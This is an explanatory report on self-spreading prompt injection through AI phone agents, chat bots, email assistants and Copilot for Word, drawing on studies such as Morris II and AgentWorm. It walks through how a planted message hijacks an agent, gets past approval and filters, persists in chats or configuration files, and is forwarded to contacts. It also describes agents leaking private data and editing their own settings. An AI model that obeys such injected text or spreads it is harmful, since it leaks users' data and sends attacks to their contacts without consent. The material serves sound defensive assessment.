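# Prompt injection that spreads itself through messaging apps operated by AI agents

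## Phone agents, prompt injection and worms

A phone agent is an AI system that operates a smartphone's apps for its user. It reads the screen and taps, types or calls functions that an app offers. People use such agents to order food or book a ride, but the agents can in principle also open and answer chats. Anyone who has the user's number can then send text for the agent to read, and the agent may mistake it for an instruction. If the instruction is to send the same text to the user's contacts, and their agents follow it too, the text spreads from phone to phone like a computer worm. As far as the public record shows, nobody had demonstrated a complete chain of this sort between phone agents or confirmed an outbreak by late November 2026, although most of the separate pieces exist.

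### How a phone agent works

A phone agent is built around a language model, which takes in text, and often images, and outputs text. Software called the agent framework connects the model to the phone. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop at the core of this process in two Android frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use.

Suppose the user asks the agent to tell Anna that he will be ten minutes late. The framework first takes an observation of the phone. On Android this is mainly the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that lists each button and text field with its text, position and possible actions. Some set-ups add a screenshot. The framework sends the observation and the user's request to the model, which returns an action, such as opening the messaging app. The framework carries out the action and takes a new observation of the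 changed screen. Finding Anna, tapping the text field, typing the message and pressing send each take another pass through this loop, which runs until the model signals that the task is done.

Frameworks rely on the accessibility tree because using it takes less computation and is more reliable than using screenshots alone. An app can also put text in the tree without drawing it on the screen, so the agent may read text that the user never sees. Even without hidden text, the agent reads a lot of what other people write. To open the chat with Anna, it may go through the chat list, which shows the first words of everyone else's latest message.

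Google is also building a way for agents to operate apps without using the screen. App developers write functions, such as one that sends a message, and the agent calls them directly. In September 2026, only Google's own software could use the Android permission for this, and a small group of Gemini testers had access, according to The Geek's *ИИ получит больше власти в Android*. Calling functions saves most of the tapping, but a function that fetches a conversation still gives the agent whatever the other people in it wrote.

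A chat-connected agent runs on a computer or server and reads and sends messages through a connection to a service such as WhatsApp or Telegram, without using a phone's screen. This affects how an injection spreads, because the agent receives the text directly and may need only a single call to send a reply. A phone agent sees a message only when a task brings it onto the screen, and it needs several correct steps in a row to send one.

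The two designs are starting to merge. Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, reports on ARTEMIS, a Google project that lets outside agents such as Claude, Codex and OpenClaw operate a real Android phone. An agent with its own chat connections could then also use the phone's apps.

### What the products may do with messages

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a phone agent available to consumers. Its task automation came first to the Pixel 11 and then to the previous year's Pixel 10. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) describes using it to shop for groceries, order food and arrange rides, none of which requires messaging a friend. Singh found the result imperfect but futuristic.

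On its support page, Google promises only "select apps", but Android Authority found a server-side list of at least 134. The global part of the list, as Lee reproduces it in *Here Are the Apps Gemini Task Automation Is Quietly Lined Up to Handle*, includes Slack, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, but not WhatsApp or Telegram. Even in a listed app, Gemini can do only the tasks it supports. The list also doesn't show whether Gemini stops for approval before it sends something. Anyone assessing a particular phone would have to test that on the installed version.

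Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android*, found evidence that OpenAI is also testing a version of its Android app that could place calls, send and receive text messages and view the screen, with the user's permission. OpenAI had not released these features when they wrote, on 27 November. Users might give permission to send texts once, during set-up, or they might have to approve each text before it is sent. Only the second would give a person the chance to stop a hijacked agent from texting the next phone. OpenAI writes in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it "often" designs agents to get a final confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, so there may be exceptions.

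Chat-connected agents had more access to personal messaging than phone agents did in 2026. OpenClaw links to WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, sends messages for its user and can carry out tasks at regular intervals on its own, according to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*. Judging by the apps each product could reach, OpenClaw most resembled a ready host for a message worm.

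### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when it comes from something the system reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, a calendar entry or a message. The payload is all of the injected text, and an agent is hijacked once it starts following the payload instead of its user's request.

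The agent is vulnerable because, on each turn of its loop, the model receives the user's request, the framework's instructions and the contents of the screen as a single stream of language. A person looking at the phone knows that a chat message comes from its sender and carries no authority over the phone. The model has to infer this from the text and any labels the framework adds. Labels help somewhat, but they are also text that the model has to interpret. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and outside data through separate channels, but language models have no equivalent separation that works reliably.

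OpenAI trains its models to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones and runs monitors that look for injections, but it still calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem". In one of its examples, which closely fits messaging, a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight, and an email from an attacker misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The breadth of the request contributes to the failure, and OpenAI advises people to ask for specific things. An odd action stands out less when the agent has been told to deal with whatever has come in than when it has a narrow task.

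How often do phone agents fall for this? Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials on physical Android phones, with two open-weight models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. They planted instructions in nine places, among them notifications, web pages, notes and contact entries, and gave the agent an innocent task that would lead it past the planted text. In eight of the nine cases the text directed the agent to open the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in its answer, which is harmless and easy to check. The researchers then read the logs and recorded how far each hijacking had got. Their averages across the different places were these:

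| Framework and model | Instruction entered the agent's reasoning or plan | Agent took at least one unrequested step | Agent completed the planted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma4:31B | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6:35B | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma4:31B | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6:35B | 33% | 28% | 15% |

The MobileRun averages include a doctored guide file inside the framework itself, which worked in every trial but which a stranger's message would not normally reach. Without that file, the completion rates fall to 80% and 49%. The notification was the closest thing to an incoming chat message. With Gemma, the agent completed the notification's planted task in 80% of trials on either framework. With Qwen, it did so in 25% of trials on MobileRun and none on Mobile-Use, though the Mobile-Use figures come from only five trials for each model.

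Adding screenshots did not reliably help. It raised the average completion rate from 85% to 90% in MobileRun's direct mode with Gemma, but lowered it from 89% to 62% in the mode where one component plans and another acts.

These percentages come from research frameworks running models of moderate size, with five trials for each configuration, so they can't be applied to Gemini or ChatGPT. But the fivefold difference between the best and worst combinations, which run the same kind of loop, shows that phone agents have no single infection rate. Estimating the rate for one product requires testing that product.

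OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. That observation is a year old and predates much of the phone automation described above.

### What makes an injection a worm

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, define a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. To spread this way, a text payload has to get into material that an agent reads, make the agent follow its instructions, and send a working copy to a place where another agent will read it.

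OpenAI's bank-statement example meets the first two and fails the third. The payload arrives by email and the agent acts on it, but the agent sends out only the user's data, which goes to the attacker. The harm stops with that user unless the attacker writes to somebody else. The build-number trials also fail the third, because they measured whether an agent would obey, and the standard task involved no onward message.

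The word "working" rules out some less obvious cases. A hijacked agent might send every contact a link to a fraudulent shop, which is spam, but nothing in the message would make the contacts' agents send it on. The agent might also send a summary of the payload, or a version with the end cut off, which the next agent reads as ordinary text. Language models readily paraphrase, so exact copying is harder for them than for a program that duplicates a file. A self-replicating prompt is a payload that makes the model reproduce the payload in its output, as in the Morris II experiment on email assistants. A hop is one passage of the payload from a hijacked agent to another agent that it then hijacks, and a worm needs hops that keep producing further hops.

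Zhou and Freeman's phrase "without human input" does not clearly cover cases where the agent shows its user a draft and the user taps "send" without reading it closely. A person has taken part, but the three requirements are still met and the text still moves to the next phone. It seems more useful to count this as a worm that a careful user could stop than to exclude it from the definition, since much of the safety of current products may depend on how carefully people read those drafts.

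The payload uses abilities that the user has deliberately given the agent, so it doesn't need a flaw in the phone's operating system. WeWorm, a worm from September 2026, instead spreads through WeChat calls by exploiting a software bug, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Fixing that bug closes the route, but a messaging agent can't do its job without the ability to read and send messages.

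### Two other things called AI worms

News reports in 2026 often used the phrase "AI worm", mostly for something other than self-spreading prompt injection. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) presented a prototype from the University of Toronto and partner institutions. This malware runs a language model on the computers it captures and uses the model to devise a separate break-in for each new target. In fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, which the team had seeded with common weaknesses, it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average.

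In October, Anthropic published research by Zhou and Freeman on models that copy themselves between cheap devices such as off-brand Android television boxes. One model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but the researchers had not password-protected the devices, as Scripps News reported in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that splitting a model across several devices is "not full propagation", because no complete copy starts up on each new machine.

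Both of these have to break into a device and find computing power there. A self-replicating prompt doesn't, because the user has already installed the agent. Guan and colleagues point out that a model company's refusals and rate limits have no effect on their worm, which brings its own model. But a self-replicating prompt that spreads between agents using companies' hosted models passes through one of those companies' systems at every hop, where the company could in principle recognise and block it. Companies don't have this opportunity when the agents use models running on their owners' own computers.

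## How a message could pass from one phone agent to the next

A payload must complete seven steps to pass from one phone agent to the next, and failing any one of them stops it.

The path from one phone agent to the next is still hypothetical because nobody has observed it from end to end. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) argues against treating separate demonstrations as evidence for a whole path, even if they cover every step.

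### One hop in order

1. The message arrives. The sender needs the user's number or username, or a group that both belong to, and the app has to put the message where the agent can see it. A block or a spam filter can end the attempt here. So can a separate folder for strangers' messages, if the agent never opens it. Later hops have an easier start than the first message, because the copy comes from one of the user's own contacts.

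2. The agent reads the message during some task. An agent that is booking a taxi may never come across the text, and one that looks only at the chat list gets the first few words, which may not include the instruction.

3. The agent adopts the instruction. Quoting or summarising the text for the user doesn't count as adopting it, by the definition that Deivasigamani and colleagues used. The step fails when the model keeps to the user's task, which is easier if the instruction has nothing to do with that task.

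4. The agent picks recipients. Some designs leave it no choice, because the reply goes to whichever chat the message came from. Otherwise the agent must be able to open the chat list or the contacts and select somebody. It may pick a delivery company's automated account, or the person who sent the payload in the first place.

5. The agent reproduces the payload. The text must still be available to the model when it writes the new message. By then a phone agent has moved through several screens, and its framework may have dropped the earlier ones or kept only a summary of them.

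6. The agent sends the copy. It needs permission to use the messaging app and must press the right button. If the product asks the user to approve each message, the request comes here. More ordinary failures are a pop-up that covers the button or a message left as a draft.

7. A recipient's agent reads the copy. The recipient needs an agent with access to that app and a task that leads it to the chat. This is probably where most copies would have stopped in 2026, when few phone agents handled personal chats. Only if the recipient's agent adopts the instruction in its turn has the payload made a hop.

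An agent can pass the payload on without following its other instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) saw this in *AgentWorm*, in experiments with OpenClaw agents connected by a simulated chat channel. Some agents' safeguards blocked the planted command, but the agents still sent the payload to others. Similarly, a phone agent could refuse to hand over bank details but still forward the request for them. Assessors therefore have to test whether an agent spreads the payload separately from whether it carries out the harmful instructions.

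### What starts the reading

The payload can't do anything until the agent reads it, and the reason for reading affects the later steps too.

When a user asks for a summary of unread chats, the agent reads a lot of text written by other people at once. But the user is waiting for an answer on the screen, and a summary doesn't require the agent to send anything, so an outgoing message would give both the user and any monitoring software a reason to be suspicious. If the user instead asks the agent to "deal with" the unread chats, an outgoing message is no longer suspicious in itself, because the task may include replying.

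A notification can deliver the text without anybody opening the chat. Android Developers' *Extend messaging notifications to Android Auto* shows that a messaging notification includes the unread messages, who sent them and whether the chat is a group. Depending on the product, an agent may read the notification as soon as it arrives or only when the user asks. In the notification test by Deivasigamani and colleagues, the user asked the agent to go through recent notifications.

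If a user has set a standing rule to auto-reply to messages, the agent reads the payload soon after it arrives and already has permission to send a response. This route is limited because the response normally goes back to the sender rather than to a new recipient.

An agent with scheduled checks looks for work at fixed intervals, perhaps while the user is asleep. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes this process in agents on computers that regularly read a stored task list. An agent writes the planted text into its task list, and a later check feeds that text back to the model. If the owner has set the check to post its results to a shared channel, or to whichever chat was last active, the text can reach other agents. A phone agent that checks the messaging app directly wouldn't need the task list, since the app already stores the message.

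The last two are zero-click, meaning the human recipient doesn't have to do anything. A notification that wakes the agent by itself is also zero-click. A worm that spreads only when someone asks for a summary might sit on one phone for minutes and on another for a week.

### Four ways of sending

| Way of sending | Who gets a copy | What the agent must be able to do | Does it reach anyone new? |
|---|---|---|---|
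| Reply to the sender | Whoever sent the payload | Answer the chat it is reading | No, in a one-to-one chat |
| Replies to others who write later | Whoever writes next | Still have the payload when it answers a different chat | Yes, as people write |
| New messages to contacts | People the agent picks | Open other chats and send there | Yes, without waiting for anyone to write |
| Post in a group | All the members | Write in the group | Yes, if the group includes people who haven't received it |

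Sending new messages to contacts is the most direct route, but it is also the hardest for a phone agent, which has to repeat the whole sending sequence for each recipient and can make a mistake each time.

A group post reaches many people at once. The agent also doesn't have to choose a target, as Zha and Wang point out about shared channels. But if the payload arrived in the same group, the other members' agents have already had the chance to read it, so a second copy adds little. The worm spreads further when the agent posts the payload in a different group, or when someone new joins.

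Zhang and colleagues give a trace in which the injection spreads when a new agent joins a group. Alice's infected agent welcomes Bob's to the group and tells it to add some steps to its configuration file. Bob's agent does so and announces that it has finished, but nothing spreads further until Carol's agent joins and says hello. Following a rule it has just saved for greeting newcomers, Bob's agent sends Carol's the same set-up steps. The trace combines a group post with a reply to a later message, and it works because the rule was still in Bob's configuration when Carol's agent arrived.

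### Why an auto-reply isn't enough

In a one-to-one chat, a worm can hardly spread beyond an agent, even one that answers every message automatically.

Suppose a hijacked agent sends the payload to a second phone, where an auto-reply agent reads it, follows its instructions and includes a copy in the reply. The reply goes back to the first phone, whose agent is already hijacked. If the first agent also replies automatically, the two can keep sending copies back and forth, but only those two agents will be hijacked. If an attacker sent the first message by hand, the reply returns the payload to the attacker.

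On Android, a reply made through a notification can go only to the conversation the notification came from. Android Developers describes a notification as representing one conversation, with a reply button that already contains that conversation's ID. Another app can supply the text of the reply but can't access that ID. An auto-reply agent with no other access to messaging therefore couldn't write to a third person, even if it followed the payload completely.

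Similarly, OpenClaw uses fixed rules to send each reply back to the channel the message came from, so the model doesn't choose where it goes, according to the documentation page *Channel routing*. But the same page says that, by default, direct messages from every channel feed into one main session. A payload from one person may therefore still be in the model's context when someone else writes. If the model repeats the payload in its reply, the routing rules deliver it to that second person. The owner can close this route by giving each sender a separate session.

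In a one-to-one chat, an auto-reply goes back to the sender, so it can't infect anyone new by itself. The payload could spread further only if the agent carries text from one chat to another (as in OpenClaw's shared session), saves the instruction in its memory or settings, or has another tool that starts new conversations, or if the chat is a group, where a reply goes to everyone.

### How well the copy survives

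A copy can spread even if its wording changes, as long as it keeps the part that makes the next agent send it on. If an agent drops the request for bank statements but keeps the instruction to copy the message, the message still spreads, but as a harmless chain letter.

A phone agent can copy the message by having the model retype it or by using the app's forward function. Retyping is a less reliable way to spread the worm because models readily paraphrase. Zha and Wang note that agents routinely summarise and reformat messages before passing them on, and that this can remove the instruction to replicate.

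Zhang and colleagues compared ways of copying a payload between agents, running 30 chains of up to five hops for each. When the agents retyped the payload, the chains averaged 3.0 hops, and a hop succeeded 74% of the time if the previous one had. The instructions became vaguer and less authoritative with retyping. The average was 4.1 hops when the agents passed on a link to a web page and 4.8 when they passed on an add-on package. In both of those methods each agent fetches the same stored file, so nothing is retyped, but whoever hosts the file can stop every later hop by deleting it. The 74% depends on more than copying, since the next agent also had to accept the instruction and alter its own configuration. The channel was simulated on one computer, without any phones.

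A message can keep most of its content even when several agents retype it in turn. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass along harmless briefs, each containing twelve invented facts, and counted how many facts were left after six hops. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% survived in every message format, and all of them survived when the instructions told the model to keep names and numbers unchanged. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. Zeng also changed a name partway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of them. Later agents usually didn't correct the error, so a payload that has lost its copying instruction is unlikely to get it back.

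Zeng's models were told to pass everything on. An agent tidying up a user's chats has no such instruction unless it is hijacked and follows the one in the payload. The results are probably better evidence of whether an agent can copy a message accurately when it tries than of how often it would try. Phone agents that use a strong cloud model are likely to copy a message accurately over several hops, while those that run a small model on the phone may not.

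Translation distorts messages further. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate news items out of English and back up to a hundred times. One item originally described a fine for a lorry driver who had lost a load of slabs. After ten round trips through Thai, it described a fine for a bus, and after a hundred, compensation for a small car that had collided with a rock. Translating through French caused much less distortion. An agent that translates messages for contacts who speak another language could corrupt a payload in the same way, though the damage would be far smaller over a few hops.

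The forward function avoids all this, because the app duplicates the message and the model only has to choose where it goes. But the app can also detect and count forwards. In a January 2019 update to an earlier post, WhatsApp (2018) limited forwarding to five chats at once. MacRumors (2020) reported that messages users had already forwarded more than five times can go to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp marks such messages with double arrows, so a human reader can see that the text didn't originate with the sender. Guiding Tech adds that an already forwarded message can go to only one group at a time. WhatsApp wrote these rules to slow rumours, and they would also slow an agent that forwards messages. They apply only to forwarding, so an assessor needs to find out which method the agent uses.

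### The message stays in the chat

Memory plays a large part in many descriptions of agent worms. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, the payload caused the agent to save it in a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. Zhang and colleagues then restarted the agents five times, and the payload was still in the file in all 90 trials.

A phone agent may have no such file and may retain nothing after it finishes a task, but the messaging app still stores the message. The next time the user asks about that conversation, the agent opens it and the old message goes into the model's input again. Zha and Wang count shared communication logs among the places where planted text can persist, alongside memory files and task lists.

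An agent that ignores an injected message may follow it later if the message stays in the chat, because models vary in their answers and a later user request may fit the message better. Resetting the agent doesn't remove the message. Somebody also has to delete it, along with any copies the agent sent to other chats. Those copies appear under the user's own name, so an agent might give them more weight than a stranger's text, although nobody appears to have tested this on phones.

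The exposure fades as new messages push the old one up the conversation, because an agent that reads only the latest screenful will stop seeing it. A search or a request to summarise the whole month's messages can lead the agent to read it again.

### An example with three people

Maya, Jonas and Leila are friends, and for simplicity they have no other contacts. Maya and Jonas each have a phone agent that can open chats and send messages without asking for approval. Leila has no agent.

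On Monday morning a stranger sends the payload to Maya. Nothing happens until lunchtime, when she asks her agent to go through her unread chats and answer anything simple. The agent reads the stranger's message, follows the instruction in it and sends copies to Jonas and Leila. Her agent is now hijacked, but the payload hasn't yet made a hop, because a person sent it to her.

Leila reads the message herself. It looks strange, so she asks Maya whether somebody has broken into her account. Leila's phone has no agent to follow the instruction, so her copy goes no further.

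In the evening, Jonas asks his agent to catch up on his chats. It reads the copy from Maya, follows the instruction and sends intact copies to his contacts, Maya and Leila. This completes the one hop in the example, from Maya's agent to Jonas's. Leila gets a second strange message. Maya's agent may read the copy from Jonas and, if it doesn't remember what happened at lunchtime, obey the instruction again. That would produce more messages but wouldn't hijack any new agents.

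Both hijacked agents did everything the payload asked, but the chain ended with them because the only other person they could reach, Leila, had no agent. If Jonas had belonged to a climbing group, a single post there might have restarted it. Leila could also restart it by accident if she forwarded the message to her brother to ask what it was and his agent read it first. If she installs an agent next month and asks it to summarise her chat with Maya, the message will still be there for the agent to read.

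### Questions for an assessor

The best way to answer these questions is to test the installed version with harmless text. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the agent can't carry the worm by itself. If all three answers are yes, the payload has a way to reach somebody new if the answer to any of questions 4 to 6 is also yes.

1. Does the agent ever read messages written by people other than its user?
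2. Can it send messages during a task in which it has read such text?
3. Can it send them without a person approving the final text and recipient?
4. Can it start a conversation, or write in a chat other than the one it is answering?
5. Can text from one person's chat still be in its context, memory or settings when it answers someone else?
6. Can it post in groups?
7. Does it read messages without a request from the user, through notifications, a standing rule or a schedule?
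8. Can it forward a message, or retype a long one without losing instructions?
9. Do any of the user's contacts have agents that read the same app?
10. After a reset, will it read old messages again?

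## Self-replicating prompts in email and documents

Researchers first tested self-replicating prompts on email assistants. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988. They write that earlier research on indirect prompt injection had raised the possibility of such malware, but describe theirs as the first worm aimed at networks of AI applications.

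*Here Comes the AI Worm* changed a lot between versions. The first, from early 2024, tests two designs: a poisoned email that the assistant stores and later copies into its replies, and an image that makes the assistant forward the email carrying it. A later version drops the image and tests the poisoned email on a much larger set of messages. The 2025 conference version renames the worm from Morris II to RAGworm, although later papers, including Matsuoka's, still use the old name.

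### A poisoned email that the assistant stores

Some email assistants look up old emails before writing a reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts each email into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, finds the stored emails whose lists are closest to that of the email it is answering, and gives those emails to the model as background. If the assistant automatically stores incoming email, anyone who can email the user can add text to the store.

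Suppose an attacker sends Priya an email containing instructions for her AI assistant, which files it. A few days later, Tom writes to her about something related. To draft a reply, the assistant retrieves several old emails, including the attacker's. It follows the attacker's instructions, so the reply to Tom contains an ordinary answer, a copy of the instructions and some private details from Priya's other emails. Tom's assistant files the reply, and the same thing can now happen to the next person who writes to Tom.

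The email program sends the reply to whoever wrote the original message, so the payload does not control who receives the copy. The private details go to Priya's correspondents rather than to the attacker, so Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as spamming or embarrassing people.

The later version of the paper defines a self-replicating prompt by what the model does with it:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

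G is the model, and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. The attacker writes j to make the model obey, r to make it copy the text, and m to give it a harmful task. The result of that task, such as a list of phone numbers, is p₂. The remaining pieces are ordinary text before and after. Since j, r and m come out as they went in, the output can serve as the next model's input. Only p changes from victim to victim, because each mailbox holds different secrets. (The paper calls p the payload, whereas here the payload is j, r and m together.)

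### First results, on one author's mailbox

In the first version, Cohen and colleagues used 50 recent emails from one author's academic account, 25 received and 25 sent. They placed the poisoned email in the store themselves and had the assistant answer the received emails one at a time. They repeated this with different numbers of stored emails, from 5 to 50, given to the model as background. The table gives their results for Gemini Pro.

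| Emails given to the model | Assistant retrieved the poisoned email | Model copied the instructions and leaked data, once it had the email | The paper's estimate of successful spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 |

An assistant that retrieves more emails is more likely to pick up the poisoned one, but the model is less likely to copy it. The worm was therefore most effective when the number of retrieved emails was in the middle of the range. With the longer backgrounds, Gemini's behaviour also depended on the poisoned email's position in the list.

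GPT-4 copied the instructions every time when it had five or ten emails as background, regardless of the poisoned email's position. For 35 to 50 emails, the paper gives two conflicting ranges for GPT-4's success rate, 30–50% and 0–30%, so its results for long backgrounds are hard to use.

### Results on 2,000 Enron emails

The later version uses the Enron collection, a public archive of emails from the collapsed energy company. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and built a store for each from 50 received and 50 sent emails, 2,000 emails in all. They added the poisoned email to every store. Gemini 1.5 Flash then did each of three jobs 1,000 times: replying to an email, expanding a draft, and writing a new email from a subject line.

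With 20 emails retrieved, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both the copied instructions and leaked data. The rate was lower for new emails because a subject line gave the assistant less text to match with the poisoned email.

The paper concludes from the 20% figure that the worm would reach a new user once in every five emails. That seems too high for ordinary use. The researchers counted a success when the model's output contained the exact instructions and at least one private item, without requiring a second assistant to receive the email and act on it. If only one in ten of Priya's correspondents had an assistant of this kind, one email in fifty would reach a possible host, and some of those hosts would already have the worm. However, the exact-match rule could undercount successes, because it misses slightly altered copies that might still work.

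Mailbox size also matters. Each store held 101 emails, so retrieving 20 meant reading about a fifth of them. Few people's mailboxes are that small, and in one with thousands of emails, the poisoned message would have to outrank far more messages to be among the 20 retrieved.

How often the assistant retrieved the poisoned email also depended on the email's ordinary opening text. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the store, it picked up the poisoned email 77.1% of the time with one opening and 19.5% with another. The main test used the opening with the higher rate. The choice of matching software had a similar effect. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the store, it picked up the poisoned email 57.1% of the time with a Google model and 19.9% with a smaller one.

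The leaked data was often wrong. In a separate test limited to email addresses, 26% of the addresses Gemini produced were not in the background material when it was given ten emails, and 37% were not when it was given a hundred. Gemini had typically made up a plausible address from a colleague's name in that material.

### The twenty-hop simulation

To test whether the instructions survive repeated copying, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders. For each order, the model wrote an email on behalf of the first employee with the poisoned email among its background material. The output became the poisoned email for the second employee, and so on. Copying and leaking both succeeded in more than 90% of runs until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received.

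Results also varied by model. With ten emails as background, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the last hop.

This is good evidence that a strong model can copy a payload many times without ruining it, which agrees with Zeng's later results on harmless briefs. But the researchers gave the model the poisoned email at every hop. In a real chain, the assistant would have to retrieve it each time, and according to the paper's other tests, it often wouldn't. An assessor therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how often a chain would reach eleven hops.

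### An image that makes the assistant forward it

The other Morris II design needs no stored emails. It targets an assistant that uses a model to classify each incoming email as spam, needing a reply or needing to be forwarded, and then acts on the result without asking the user.

Cohen and colleagues built an assistant of this kind around LLaVA, an open model that reads text and images. The model correctly sorted a real advertisement for a shop's holiday sale as spam. The researchers then made small changes, hardly noticeable to a person, to the pixels of the attached picture until the model sorted the same email as one to forward. This required a copy of the model, which is easy to get for LLaVA but not for a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

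As with a chat app's forward function, the model doesn't have to retype anything. The email program forwards the picture unchanged unless another program resizes or compresses it along the way.

The assistant also picks the recipients. It gave LLaVA eight earlier emails and prompted the model to pick out the people in them who might be interested. Over 80 runs, LLaVA chose people from the last five emails more than half the time, and people from the first three less than 34% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test after replacing one of the eight with an email carrying the same advertisement, as though a contact had already sent the worm. LLaVA didn't choose that contact more often than the others. The researchers took this as a sign that the worm would keep moving to new people, but LLaVA didn't avoid the contact either, so some copies would go back to where they came from.

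There is much less evidence for this design than for the stored email. It comes from one advertisement and one small model, and the paper doesn't measure a rate of spread because it assumes the email is always forwarded once the model classifies it as one to forward. But this design is more like a phone agent that can open any chat, because the assistant chooses whom to write to.

### How far Morris II supports a real worm

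The researchers ran all these experiments on assistants they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a worm. The stored-email design works on a real product only if the product files incoming mail automatically, retrieves it for later replies, and sends those replies without a person stopping them. Matsuoka points out that the "zero-click" label depends on this automatic filing and retrieval.

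A person would have a good chance of stopping the prompt from spreading. In the scenario in the paper's later version, the assistant writes a draft and the user sends it. The sample output is a normal business reply followed by the copied instructions and a numbered list of private information, which somebody who read to the end of the draft would surely notice. Cohen and colleagues accept that the leaked data would stay visible even if an attacker hid the instructions. In the first version, they argue that users shouldn't have to make up for a system's weaknesses.

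Zhang and colleagues dismiss the Morris II set-ups as "toy sandboxes", which is largely right. They also say that the spread stops once the assistant retrieves different emails. That goes a little too far, because the poisoned email stays in the store and can be retrieved again when someone writes about a related subject.

The stored-email attack also seems to work on models newer than those of early 2024. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated it with Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found it still effective. In that test, the matching software rated the worm's email as similar to ordinary ones, so a filter based only on subject matter would have trouble finding it.

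Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google before publication. Google classified the behaviour as intended in January 2024, though its AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in Google's own systems, later asked to meet them. The paper's updated version also presents a detector called the Virtual Donkey. Cohen and colleagues predicted in the first version that such worms might appear in real products within two or three years. Nearly three years later, there is no confirmed outbreak, but researchers have found self-copying instructions that work in a commercial product.

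### OpenAI's automated attacker

The main Morris II tests used one fixed text for each design. An attacker could instead try thousands of versions and keep the ones that worked. OpenAI has automated this search with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. The company also uses GPT-Red to train its products to resist injections.

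On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* that it had rewarded GPT-Red for injections that copied themselves. A reward is a score that the model learns to increase during training. The cases covered email, files and Slack, a workplace chat service.

Of the seven steps of a hop, the examples show an agent reading the payload, adopting it and writing it out again, but they don't show a second agent picking up the copy. How soon one might do so depends on where the copy is. A copy in a file isn't read until somebody's agent opens the file. A Slack message can reach every agent that reads the channel, which makes Slack the closest of the three to a group chat on a phone.

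OpenAI's search makes a failed test attack less reassuring. A phone agent that ignores the Morris II text may still follow another version found by an attacker that learns from each refusal.

### The Copilot for Word worm

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found self-copying instructions that worked in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. He disclosed them on 28 July 2026 but withheld the exact text, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. His earlier work dealt with injections that affect a single exchange with an AI system, according to CyberInsider, and he showed that these could persist from one document to the next.

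The attacker hides instructions in a document as white text on a white page. Word removes the formatting before it passes the text to the model, so Copilot reads the hidden lines like any others. When a user asks Copilot to draft something from that document, Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the request, changing figures in the new document and copying the hidden text into it.

According to Måløy, whom Willison quotes, the new document can then infect others even when the attacker's original is no longer present. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that alters a company's financial report. Anyone who later used the report as a template would set off the instructions again.

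This worm depends on several user actions to spread. Someone has to choose the infected file as a source or template and ask Copilot to work with it. For the instructions to reach another person's Copilot, someone also has to share the new document, and the recipient has to use it in the same way. Otherwise, the instructions only move among one user's files, and no new agent is hijacked. Many people could use a popular template within a week, but months might pass before anyone used a typical report as a source again.

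A Morris II draft displays its instructions to anyone who reads it, but the Word worm's instructions are hidden, so the user sees a normal document with some wrong numbers in it. Asking the user to check the document before sending it would probably not stop the Word worm unless the software also revealed hidden text.

Måløy first told Microsoft about the problem in March, 144 days before he published. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reported that the worm survived both a patch and a model upgrade during that time. The Next Web also said it still worked at the time of disclosure. Both accounts describe Copilot as it was in the summer, so an organisation that relies on it should test the current version.

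### From email to chat

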